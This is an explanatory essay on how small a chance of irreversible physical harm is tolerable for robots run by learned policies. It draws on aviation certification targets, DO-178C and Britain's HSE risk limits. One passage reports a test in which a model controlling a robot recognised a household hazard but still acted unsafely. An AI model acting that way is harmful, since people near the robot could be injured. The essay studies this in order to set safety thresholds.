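# How small a chance of irreversible physical harm is tolerable in robots run by learned policies

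## What the question is and how the risk is measured

A robot arm in a family kitchen is putting clean plates into a cupboard when a four-year-old climbs onto a stool beside it. The arm has made the same movement thousands of times without trouble, but this time it swings too fast and passes close to the child's head. Usually such a swing does no harm, but very rarely the arm strikes the child, who dies or loses an eye. The robot learned that movement in training rather than from an engineer's instructions, and the people who trained it can make the movement rarer but can't show that it will never happen. Is any chance of such harm tolerable? If so, how small must it be, and how could anyone know that it is that small?

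Engineers have asked these questions for decades about aircraft and factory machines, whose behaviour people designed piece by piece. The same questions now apply to robots that learn their behaviour and operate in homes and streets, where no fence separates them from people nearby.

### Learned policies and their rare errors

In robotics, a policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Programmers wrote the policies of older industrial robots by hand. A learned policy comes from training, in which a computer adjusts the millions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs are good on the training data. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the robot will do in a kitchen it has never seen.

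In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns to reproduce what they did in each situation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that a small error can move the robot into a state the demonstrator rarely visited. The policy then has to act without examples and makes further errors, which compound. Engineers can run the policy, ask an expert for the right action in the states it reached, and train it again. But if the expert demonstrates only safe movements, the robot has no example of what to do when its arm is already moving too fast beside a child.

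In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on how they turn out, and is trained to make the well-rewarded ones more likely. Recent systems combine this with learning from demonstrations. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes robots that were first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then practised real tasks with rewards and human corrections. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and the failure rate roughly halved on some of the hardest tasks. These failures were spoiled coffees or badly folded shirts, not injuries, but they help show the scale of improvement needed to make failures very rare. Getting from one failure in a hundred to one in a billion takes about 23 halvings.

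Developers cannot easily list the dangerous errors and train them away. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, explain that this is hard because the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and because dangerous events are so rare that most of the available data contain almost no information about them. Homes make both problems worse. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points to their visual variety, the ambiguous instructions people give and the presence of untrained users nearby, and adds that current models still rely on memorised training scenes. This reliance on familiar conditions can be severe. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, cite a test in which changes to the camera view cut one policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. Ordinary trials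 are also a weak check on rare errors. By the same survey's calculation, a robot that completes 50 independent trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

A robot controller can become more competent without becoming safer. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) describes tests of robot controllers in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised a household risk but still behaved unsafely when it controlled the robot. Some learned policies did little harm but also completed few tasks. Further training on hazard-free demonstrations made them better at the harmless tasks but also more likely to carry out the hazardous ones.

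### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (2010), which defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In the kitchen example, the moving arm is the hazard and the fractured skull is the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. The standard distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures, such as capping the arm's speed, from the risk that remains after everyone's, including users' measures such as parents keeping the child out of the room.

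ISO's draft revision of the standard, *Safety of machinery* (2025), grades severity as slight injury, serious injury or death, and also takes into account whether one event can hurt several people. Probability depends on how often and how long people are near the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and whether people can get out of the way. Under the draft, designers should consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if it is not very probable, and should not treat an absence of accidents as evidence of low risk. Two of its provisions are relevant to learned policies in homes: it includes children, who may have very little awareness of a machine's hazards, among the people designers must consider, and it lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence as a cause of malfunction. DIN, the German standards body, set 14 September 2026 as the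 deadline for public comment on the draft in its notice, *Safety of machinery* (2026).

However, a robot can work as its makers intended and still hurt a person standing in the wrong place. In June 2026 a video spread of a humanoid robot kicking a small child. *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026) placed the incident in China, and *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reported that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". The kick may have had nothing to do with a learned policy.

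Irreversible harm is harm that no later action or learning can undo, such as death, blindness or the loss of a hand. It is a narrower class than serious harm, which includes injuries that usually heal, such as a broken wrist. The destruction of things can also be irreversible, and Gao and colleagues include both human injury and equipment damage under "irreversible harm". The two need to be separated when deciding what is tolerable, because an insurer can pay for a wrecked robot or a burnt kitchen and leave the owner roughly where they were before. ISO 12100 does not cover damage to property.

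Robot tests do not always separate injury to people from damage to property. The labelling rules of *LEASH* (2026) count both an arm about to hit a person and an arm that strikes the tabletop as "harm", because judging how close each run came to real damage would make the labels inconsistent. The rule is sensible for comparing models, but the resulting harm rate cannot be compared with a limit on deaths. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes incidents of both kinds. A Unitree H1 humanoid lost control and damaged equipment during testing in July 2025, and a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Some hazards could cause either kind of harm. A robot that heats a metal bowl in a microwave oven, an example from He and colleagues, may scorch a worktop or burn down a house with people inside.

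### Why trial and error needs errors that can be made good

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and so, less visibly, does releasing a robot and correcting whatever goes wrong. Both work because a learner that does badly at first can make up for it later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes this. Sometimes the assumption is explicit, as when the theorist resets the learner to its starting point after every attempt. Sometimes it is implicit, as when the learner is scored only on whether it does as well as possible from its current state. A car that has just crashed can easily pass that test, even though, as Plaut and colleagues put it, the car cannot make up for the crash by driving superbly later.

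Averages can also mislead when harm is irreversible. Learning theory usually aims for an average loss per step that shrinks toward zero over time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, which is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step. Suppose a learner improves steadily, so that its chance of a fatal error is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. Over 1,000 steps, the average chance of a fatal error is about 0.65% per step and still falling, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, or 1 in 1,001.

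Developers move the trial and error into simulators, where a crash does no physical harm. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues argue, however, that a sufficiently general robot will meet situations in the world that its training did not contain. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) cites some direct evidence on how well simulated safety carries over. On a benchmark called ManiGuard, success in simulation tracked success on real robots, but the rate of safety violations in simulation did not track the rate on real robots. Researchers also use mathematical proofs to study what a learner can still achieve when a single error cannot be undone. The usual remedy in that work is to let the learner ask a human mentor for help.

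### The arithmetic

Let p be the chance of an irreversible harm in one exposure, and let there be n exposures. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of at least one harm is close to n × p when n × p is well below one, and approaches certainty as n × p grows. If p is one in a million, a million exposures give a 63% chance of at least one harm. The formula does not require the exposures to be independent, as long as p is the chance of harm in an exposure given no earlier harm, and p stays constant. If p varies, the chance of no harm is the product of the chances of avoiding harm in each exposure, as in the example of the improving learner.

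An exposure can be an action, a task, an hour, a mile or a year, and a rate means little without its unit. A policy that issues ten commands a second issues 36,000 an hour, so one harm per million commands would amount to one every 28 hours. Reducing that to one harm per million hours would require a chance of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per command. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour equals about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per five-minute task, or 4 × 10⁻⁸ per mile for a vehicle that averages 25 miles an hour.

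Published thresholds also come in different units. A paper by He and colleagues quotes 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for crashes of self-driving cars, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft (one catastrophic failure in a billion hours) and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. Ranking them requires exposure figures. At 10⁻⁴ per item, a robot that handles 500 items an hour would fail once every 20 hours, though the failures may not be of a kind that hurts anyone.

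An example fleet of 10,000 household robots, each running for 2,000 hours a year, runs for a total of 2 × 10⁷ hours a year. The last column of the table treats these hours as independent, with the same rate of harm in each.

| Irreversible harms per robot-hour | Yearly chance for one robot | Expected harms a year, whole fleet | Chance of at least one in a year, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 500 | 20 | almost 100% |
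| 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 500,000 | 0.02 | 2% |

The yearly chance that a robot injures someone differs from the yearly chance that it injures a particular person. If four people live with a robot that runs 2,000 hours a year, and each event injures one of them, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour gives them an average risk of 1 in 2,000 a year. A child who likes to stand at the counter would face a higher risk than the others. Averages can hide this unevenness, which is why some researchers score policies by conditional value at risk, the average outcome within a stated worst fraction of cases.

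Independence is the weakest assumption in the table. The 10,000 robots run copies of one policy, so they share any fault in it. Gao and colleagues describe a small working example in which sixteen two-armed robots pool their experience and receive the improved policy back. Suppose that a software update has a 1% chance of containing a fault that causes irreversible harm at 10⁻⁴ per hour, and is otherwise harmless. The average rate, given this uncertainty, is 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the expected number of harms in a year is 20, as in the first row. But there is a 99% chance that the update causes no harms and a 1% chance that it causes about 2,000 in the year if nobody intervenes.

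Using copies of the same policy also has a benefit, because one repair fixes every robot. An operator who notices the first few injuries and halts the fleet can prevent most of the 2,000. This depends on how quickly people report injuries and who has the authority to shut down the fleet, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that no chance of killing or maiming a person is tolerable. This is appealing in the kitchen case, because the child agreed to nothing and gains nothing from tidy cupboards that could make up for a death. Taken literally, though, it forbids far more than robots. ISO states in its draft that all products include hazards and therefore some residual risk, and He and colleagues know of no self-driving car that has been shown to be free of crashes in real traffic. A defender of this answer can apply the demand to the robot's body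 instead of its policy. An arm too light and slow to break a bone needs no proof about its software, at least while it isn't holding something dangerous, such as a knife.

Another answer is that any chance is tolerable if the benefits exceed the harms. Twenty deaths a year would then be acceptable if the same robots prevented thirty fatal falls among elderly owners. The difficulty is that the people killed are not the people saved. This is a more serious problem when the benefit is convenience, because if saved time can be weighed against deaths at all, enough saved half-hours will outweigh a death.

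The remaining answer sets a ceiling on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, and requires the people responsible to keep reducing the risk below it as far as is practicable. This protects the individual in a way that a sum of benefits does not, without requiring the impossible. But somebody has to choose the ceiling. ISO's draft defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society" but gives no figure. He and colleagues quote a crash threshold for self-driving cars that only half the respondents in a survey found acceptable. A ceiling on the hourly rate also doesn't limit the total number of irreversible harms. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, ten million household robots would still cause about 20 a year.

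## The airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators decided decades ago that a failure that would bring down an airliner may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. People who ask how safe an autonomous machine should be often start from that figure. But it applies separately to each way of losing the aircraft, and regulators have never applied it to software mistakes, which would include most errors of a learned policy.

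The rule for large aircraft is section 25.1309 of the United States airworthiness regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a very similar rule in its specifications, CS-25. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised its version in August 2024. According to the FAA's notice, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the revision brings the American text closer to the European one and limits the risk from failures that nobody notices when they happen. The probabilities are in the accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

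### Severity and permitted probability

A manufacturer first lists the aircraft's failure conditions. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or the people in or near it, such as the loss of all rudder control, whatever combination of faults caused it. Engineers judge the severity of each condition, which determines the highest probability allowed for it. The last column of the table gives the level of rigour that DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, requires for each severity.

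| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
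| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probabilities are averages over the working life of every aircraft of a type, and the FAA treats them as orders of magnitude. In the hazardous and catastrophic classes, a calculated value up to three times the limit can still pass.

Under these definitions, a robot failure that killed one child in a kitchen would be hazardous rather than catastrophic. The airliner scale would therefore allow such failures at a rate of up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the 10⁻⁹ allowed for catastrophic ones. For the example fleet of 10,000 household robots, that comes to two deaths a year. But according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the stricter figure to small electric air taxis that will carry passengers over congested areas, not just to aircraft that carry hundreds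 of people.

The FAA also defines the classes in words: a catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning it is not expected to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. Whether 10⁻⁹ per flight hour meets that definition depends on the size of the fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they log 75 million hours, and a condition with that rate has about a 7% chance of ever occurring. With millions of household robots, the same rate would produce several events every year, so a maker would need a much lower rate to meet the verbal definition.

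A further requirement is that no single failure may be catastrophic, "regardless of its probability". If one bolt holds the aircraft together, a manufacturer cannot defend the design by showing that the bolt breaks only once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but it forbids manufacturers from using probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies.

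### How regulators arrived at 10⁻⁹

The figure comes from Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. They estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems rather than causes such as weather or pilot error. They reasoned that systems on the new aircraft should do no worse, so all catastrophic system failures together should stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

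At first they gave no figure for an individual catastrophic condition. But they found during Concorde's certification that adding up every hazard to check the total was laborious and not very practical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since.

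Only the accident rate resembles a measurement, and it is given only as an order of magnitude. The 10% is a rough estimate. The hundred conditions are a convention, and Sassofia (2024), a training firm that restates EASA's version of the derivation, describes that assumption as arbitrary. Dividing the risk equally among them is also a convention, since nothing suggests that a hundred different failures would be equally likely. If the regulators had assumed a thousand conditions, the target would be 10⁻¹⁰. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, all at the current limit, would comply on each one but have three times the intended total rate of catastrophic failure.

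The derivation also contains a judgement about what is tolerable, since the regulators accepted the risk that systems already posed to passengers and asked that it not rise. That was reasonable for an industry with a long accident record and passengers who chose to fly. Household robots have no such record. Anyone repeating the calculation for them would need a rate of serious harm from comparable machines, the share due to the control system, and a count of the ways the robot can kill someone. The count may be the hardest to supply, because a learned policy does not come with a list of its possible mistakes.

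The FAA warns that its probability values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", and that a calculation that meets them is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. The agency keeps them because they have worked acceptably in service alongside engineering judgement and the ban on catastrophic single failures.

### Broken parts and mistaken designs

Engineers cannot observe a rate of 10⁻⁹ directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. They calculate it from the failure rates of components, which are high enough to measure, and from the way the design combines them. Suppose that an aircraft crashes only if a valve and its backup both fail. The backup fails once in a million hours, but nobody notices until a mechanic tests it. If mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is already broken at any moment is at most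 1 in 1,000. If the main valve also fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both is at most

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The numbers match an example in the FAA's guidance on hidden failures. Two ordinary valves and a maintenance schedule have produced an extraordinary rate.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If a single leak or a wrong instruction to mechanics can disable both valves, the true rate could be thousands of times higher. The FAA therefore treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely. Engineers look for shared causes by checking, among other things, which parts are installed side by side and what a burst tyre or a fire could damage at once.

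Software does not fit this calculation, because it doesn't wear out and its parts have no failure rates to multiply. A wrong instruction is in the program from the day it is written, and the same inputs in the same state will trigger it every time. The FAA defines a failure as a component no longer functioning as intended, and an error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

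To deal with errors, aviation relies on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting them before the aircraft flies. The FAA explains that engineers could once test simple systems exhaustively, but that complex ones have too many possible states. The software standard DO-178C requires more work when a malfunction would be more severe. Developers must meet 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A, which covers software whose malfunction could be catastrophic. For many of the level A objectives, someone other than the author must check the work. Developers must trace the code to written requirements, and at level A their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome. Meeting level A shows that the work was done carefully, but it doesn't give a probability of failure. Engineers do the safety analysis as if the software were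 correct.

Developers can trace a line of conventional code to a requirement, but they can't do the same for the numbers in a neural network. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by two bodies that write aviation standards, contrasts software that people design for other people to read with a model whose details a machine produced from data. Even if developers review the program that runs the network and it contains no errors, the robot arm may still swing at a child without any part having failed.

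Redundancy does not help much either. Copies of a network share its faults, and even networks with different structures may make the same mistake if they learned from the same data, because they all lack examples of the same situations. Under the FAA's definition, their mistakes would count as one failure unless the manufacturer could show that the mistakes were independent.

### How aviation authorities treat learned components

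EASA classifies artificial intelligence systems by how much they leave to people. A level 1 system assists a person, a level 2 system acts under a person's oversight, and a level 3 system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A household robot that works while the parents are in another room would be level 3.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. They set general standards for AI systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) extended its draft technical guidance to reinforcement learning and level 3. The agency has not offered to relax its targets. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in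 September, EASA (2026) wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The FAA has focused more on learning from manufacturers' individual applications before setting broader standards.

The joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE is more specific about what engineers may do. Its first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes any component whose failure would call for a level above C, so a network under this standard may not be solely responsible for preventing a hazardous or catastrophic condition. SAE and EUROCAE describe this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the target date for publication has moved from June 2026 to the end of December. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft and schedules a report on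 reinforcement learning for mid-2027.

Some household policies would fall within the permitted methods, because imitation learning is learning from labelled examples and a developer can freeze the policy before selling the robot. But a policy that could kill even one person would need level B on the airliner scale, which is above the limit. The first edition excludes policies that learn by trial and error or keep learning in the home, however minor the harm they could cause.

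The draft also departs from the older view of software, which matters for robots. SAE International and EUROCAE state that a deployed model is software and is therefore either correct or incorrect, like any other program. In the same presentation, they describe safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. At least one of these descriptions seems incomplete. A network that misreads one image in ten thousand is not correct in DO-178C's sense, and once an authority accepts some errors, it has to decide how rare they must be.

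ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, shows what containing such errors requires. It chooses turns using a very large precomputed table, which scores every turn the aircraft could make for each combination of distance, bearing, heading and speed. The table needs more memory than many aircraft computers have, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in far less space. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) used this kind of compression as a test case for EASA's guidance in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*.

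A network that matches the table almost everywhere could still advise a turn into the other aircraft in some rare encounter. In 2021 engineers from Airbus, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and other organisations proposed a remedy. They divided the possible inputs into small regions and used a mathematical checker to try to prove, in each region, that the network's advice agreed with the table. Where the proof failed, the aircraft would ignore the network and use a stored piece of the original table. A short conventional program would choose between them, and engineers could develop that program under the existing standards. This was a research design and was not in service.

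This remedy suits the problem unusually well because the inputs are a handful of numbers and the table supplies a reference answer for each combination. A kitchen robot receives camera images made of millions of numbers, and nobody has a table of correct arm movements to compare its policy with. A conventional monitor could still cap the arm's speed when a person is close, but it would first have to detect the person. If it relies on a neural network that processes the same camera images, the monitor and the policy may both miss the person.

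### What else keeps airliners safe

The airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024. If a flight lasts about two hours, that is a little under one fatal accident per ten million flight hours, roughly a tenth of the rate that the British regulators started from. It is still nearly a hundred times 10⁻⁹, but it covers accidents from every cause, whereas the target covers one failure condition. The fairer comparison is with the total of 10⁻⁷ that the regulators allowed for all catastrophic system failures, and the actual rate from all causes is now about that low.

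This record supports the approach as a whole, but it can't confirm the individual estimates of 10⁻⁹, since almost none of these failures has ever occurred. It also doesn't show how much of the safety comes from the aircraft itself, because air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, mechanics inspect them on a fixed schedule, and pilots fly within approved limits of speed, weight and weather. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* lists crew performance and error as significant factors in most accidents, but also notes that most crew errors have no significant effect or are caught in time. Pilots also deal with many equipment failures before these become accidents. A child beside a robot arm has no training, and may interfere with the robot as well as be harmed by it. The robot does have the advantage that it can usually stop, as factory machines do, while an aircraft in flight cannot.

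Independent investigators also examine accidents and publish their findings, though their recommendations can take a long time to become law. The FAA presents its 2024 rule as a response to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommendations dating back to 1999, when the board asked for more reliable rudder systems. No comparable body routinely investigates every serious injury from a household robot. Without one, a manufacturer could keep relying on a mistaken assumption long after the first person was hurt.

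The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how much depends on such assumptions. Boeing had added software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and counteract it. Under that rating, a failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour was acceptable. So was relying on a single sensor, because the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights. The crews faced several alarms at once and could not regain control, and 346 people died.

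The software had worked as its designers specified. The aircraft had made only about half a million flights, so the crash rate was between one and two per million flight hours, more than a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of the pilots' response had not reproduced the alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Five years earlier, the board had asked the FAA to make manufacturers justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology.

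The FAA's current guidance responds to this, and to an instruction from Congress to document how quickly pilots react. Manufacturers should verify that pilots will notice a warning and can act on it in time, and should consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. But the FAA still holds that nobody can usefully calculate the probability of pilot error. If specialists judge the warning recognisable and the workload reasonable, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the pilots succeed. The calculation can therefore track component failures to one in a billion while treating the pilots' chance of failure as effectively zero.

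A robot maker could make the same mistake even with correct arithmetic. Suppose it rates a fast arm swing as minor because a parent will be watching and will press the stop button. On the airliner scale, that rating permits the swing once in a thousand hours. If the parent is in another room, the swing can kill, and that rate is ten thousand times too high.

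## Britain's limits on the yearly risk of death

The airliner target limits how often a machine may fail, whereas Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, limits a person's yearly risk of death from any failure. The ceiling is about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Below it, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of further cuts would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A robot that a family buys and operates would come mainly under product safety law, but HSE's figures still show how much risk of death a regulator has let some people impose on others.

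### From one power station to every workplace

The framework began with a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk for the public and Parliament to debate. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), revised in 1992, many experts at the time thought the subject too difficult for most people. HSE held that the final judgement belongs to "the people who have to bear the risks" and not to experts alone.

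The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is.

HSE extended the framework to all industries in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Risks above the ceiling are unacceptable, and the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons. Yearly risks below one in a million, for workers and the public alike, are broadly acceptable, and inspectors usually ask for nothing more. Risks between the two are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE describes the figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

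Like the airliner target, Britain's limits start from risks that people already faced. The consultancy Risktec traces the ceiling for workers to the death rates of high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. The ceiling for the public is a tenth of that, a fraction chosen by judgement. One in a million is about the yearly risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home.

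HSE concedes that the ceilings "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, as did about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related trades, so the risk even in these industries was less than a tenth of the workers' ceiling. The public ceiling is high for a child. About 1 in 8,700 British girls aged 5 to 14 died in 1999 from all causes, so a robot that added the 1 in 10,000 risk this ceiling allows would nearly double their risk of death.

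HSE applies a stricter figure when people can still avoid a hazard cheaply. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a yearly risk of death above 10 in a million, a tenth of the public ceiling. Refusing permission costs little compared with altering existing homes or plants. Household robots are more like the new housing than the existing plant, because most families have not bought one yet.

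### Gross disproportion

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, where the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The case is a weaker authority than its fame suggests, because it was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and came before the 1974 Act that HSE enforces, as SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out.

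The ALARP test requires more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which justifies spending on safety only until costs equal benefits. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, which means that removing a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worth about £10 to an average person. Suppose that a padded cover for a kitchen arm cuts the yearly risk of death for each of four residents from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over ten years it prevents 0.0004 deaths on average, worth £400 before discounting. If the cover costs £300, the maker should fit it under either test. If it costs £1,000, it fails ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but ALARP may still require it, because a cost two and a half times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. If it costs £100,000, the maker can leave it off.

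HSE has set no fixed ratio, but under its principles for inspectors, the ratio should rise with the size of the risk. The principles also require a small company to meet the same standard as a large one, even if it says it can't afford to.

Most employers never do this calculation. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice. If a new technology has no established good practice, HSE expects the employer to follow existing practice as far as it applies and then ask what more is reasonable. When nobody can estimate how likely an event is, HSE assumes that it will happen and looks only at the consequences. Under this approach, a maker that can't justify any estimate of how often a robot arm run by a learned policy will hit a child should design the arm on the assumption that it will.

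Critics of ALARP complain that it makes standards creep upward. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), from a government-commissioned review led by John Fingleton, argues that the nuclear industry and its regulators came to stress "as low as" over "reasonably practicable". One example starts from the one-in-a-million threshold. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) combined it with the standard assumption that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's risk of fatal cancer:

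10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. ONR's figure was a guide to when inspectors should stop asking for improvements, but companies and inspectors treated it as a target. A published threshold for robots could easily become a target too.

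In its March 2026 response, the UK government promised an expert panel on tolerable risk in the nuclear industry but ruled out changing HSE's limits for other sectors. ONR (2026) has since proposed replacing its numerical targets with "risk indicators". American regulators are going further with a proposal to drop the closely related rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", as reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

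### From a yearly risk to an hourly rate

Dividing HSE's limits on yearly risk by the hours of exposure in a year gives hourly limits that can be compared with failure rates. The table shows these hourly limits for someone who spends 2,000 hours a year near a robot.

| Limit | Yearly risk of death | Deaths per hour of exposure | Expected deaths a year among 10,000 people at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
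| Ceiling for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 |
| Ceiling for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 |

The lowest rate is half the airliner figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the airliner figure covers a single failure condition, while HSE's covers everything about the activity that could kill the person. A household robot can also topple over or catch fire. If those dangers account for half the risk allowed by the public ceiling, the limit for the learned policy is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

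A limit on each person's yearly risk permits a higher hourly rate when each person is exposed for less time, so it can still allow many deaths in total. Suppose a hired robot spends 20 hours a year in each of 100 homes, with one person near it at a time. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, nobody's yearly risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, but a fleet of 10,000 such robots would kill about 100 people a year.

HSE anticipated a version of this, in which an employer keeps each worker's exposure short by regularly dismissing and replacing workers. It therefore assesses risk for a "hypothetical person" with a fixed pattern of exposure, such as a child who is always in the house nearest a nuclear site. The equivalent for a kitchen robot would be a child who stands at the counter whenever the arm is moving. HSE also expects basic precautions however brief the exposure, so if good practice calls for a guard on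 a machine, the guard stays on even when the machine is used for only a minute.

### Permanent injuries and accidents that kill many

The three numerical limits count only deaths, so a robot that blinded someone every week but never killed anyone would satisfy them all. This is a large omission for robot arms. HSE reports that about 1,500 British workers a year suffer a major non-fatal injury from moving machinery, and some of these injuries are permanent. The ALARP duty still applies to non-fatal injuries, and HSE can put a monetary value on preventing them by comparing them with deaths, but there is no yearly risk of blindness or amputation above which an activity has to stop.

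Limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people die together. HSE believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. It calls the danger of many deaths at once "societal risk" and has a separate criterion for it. At a major industrial site, HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from the refineries and chemical stores at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable.

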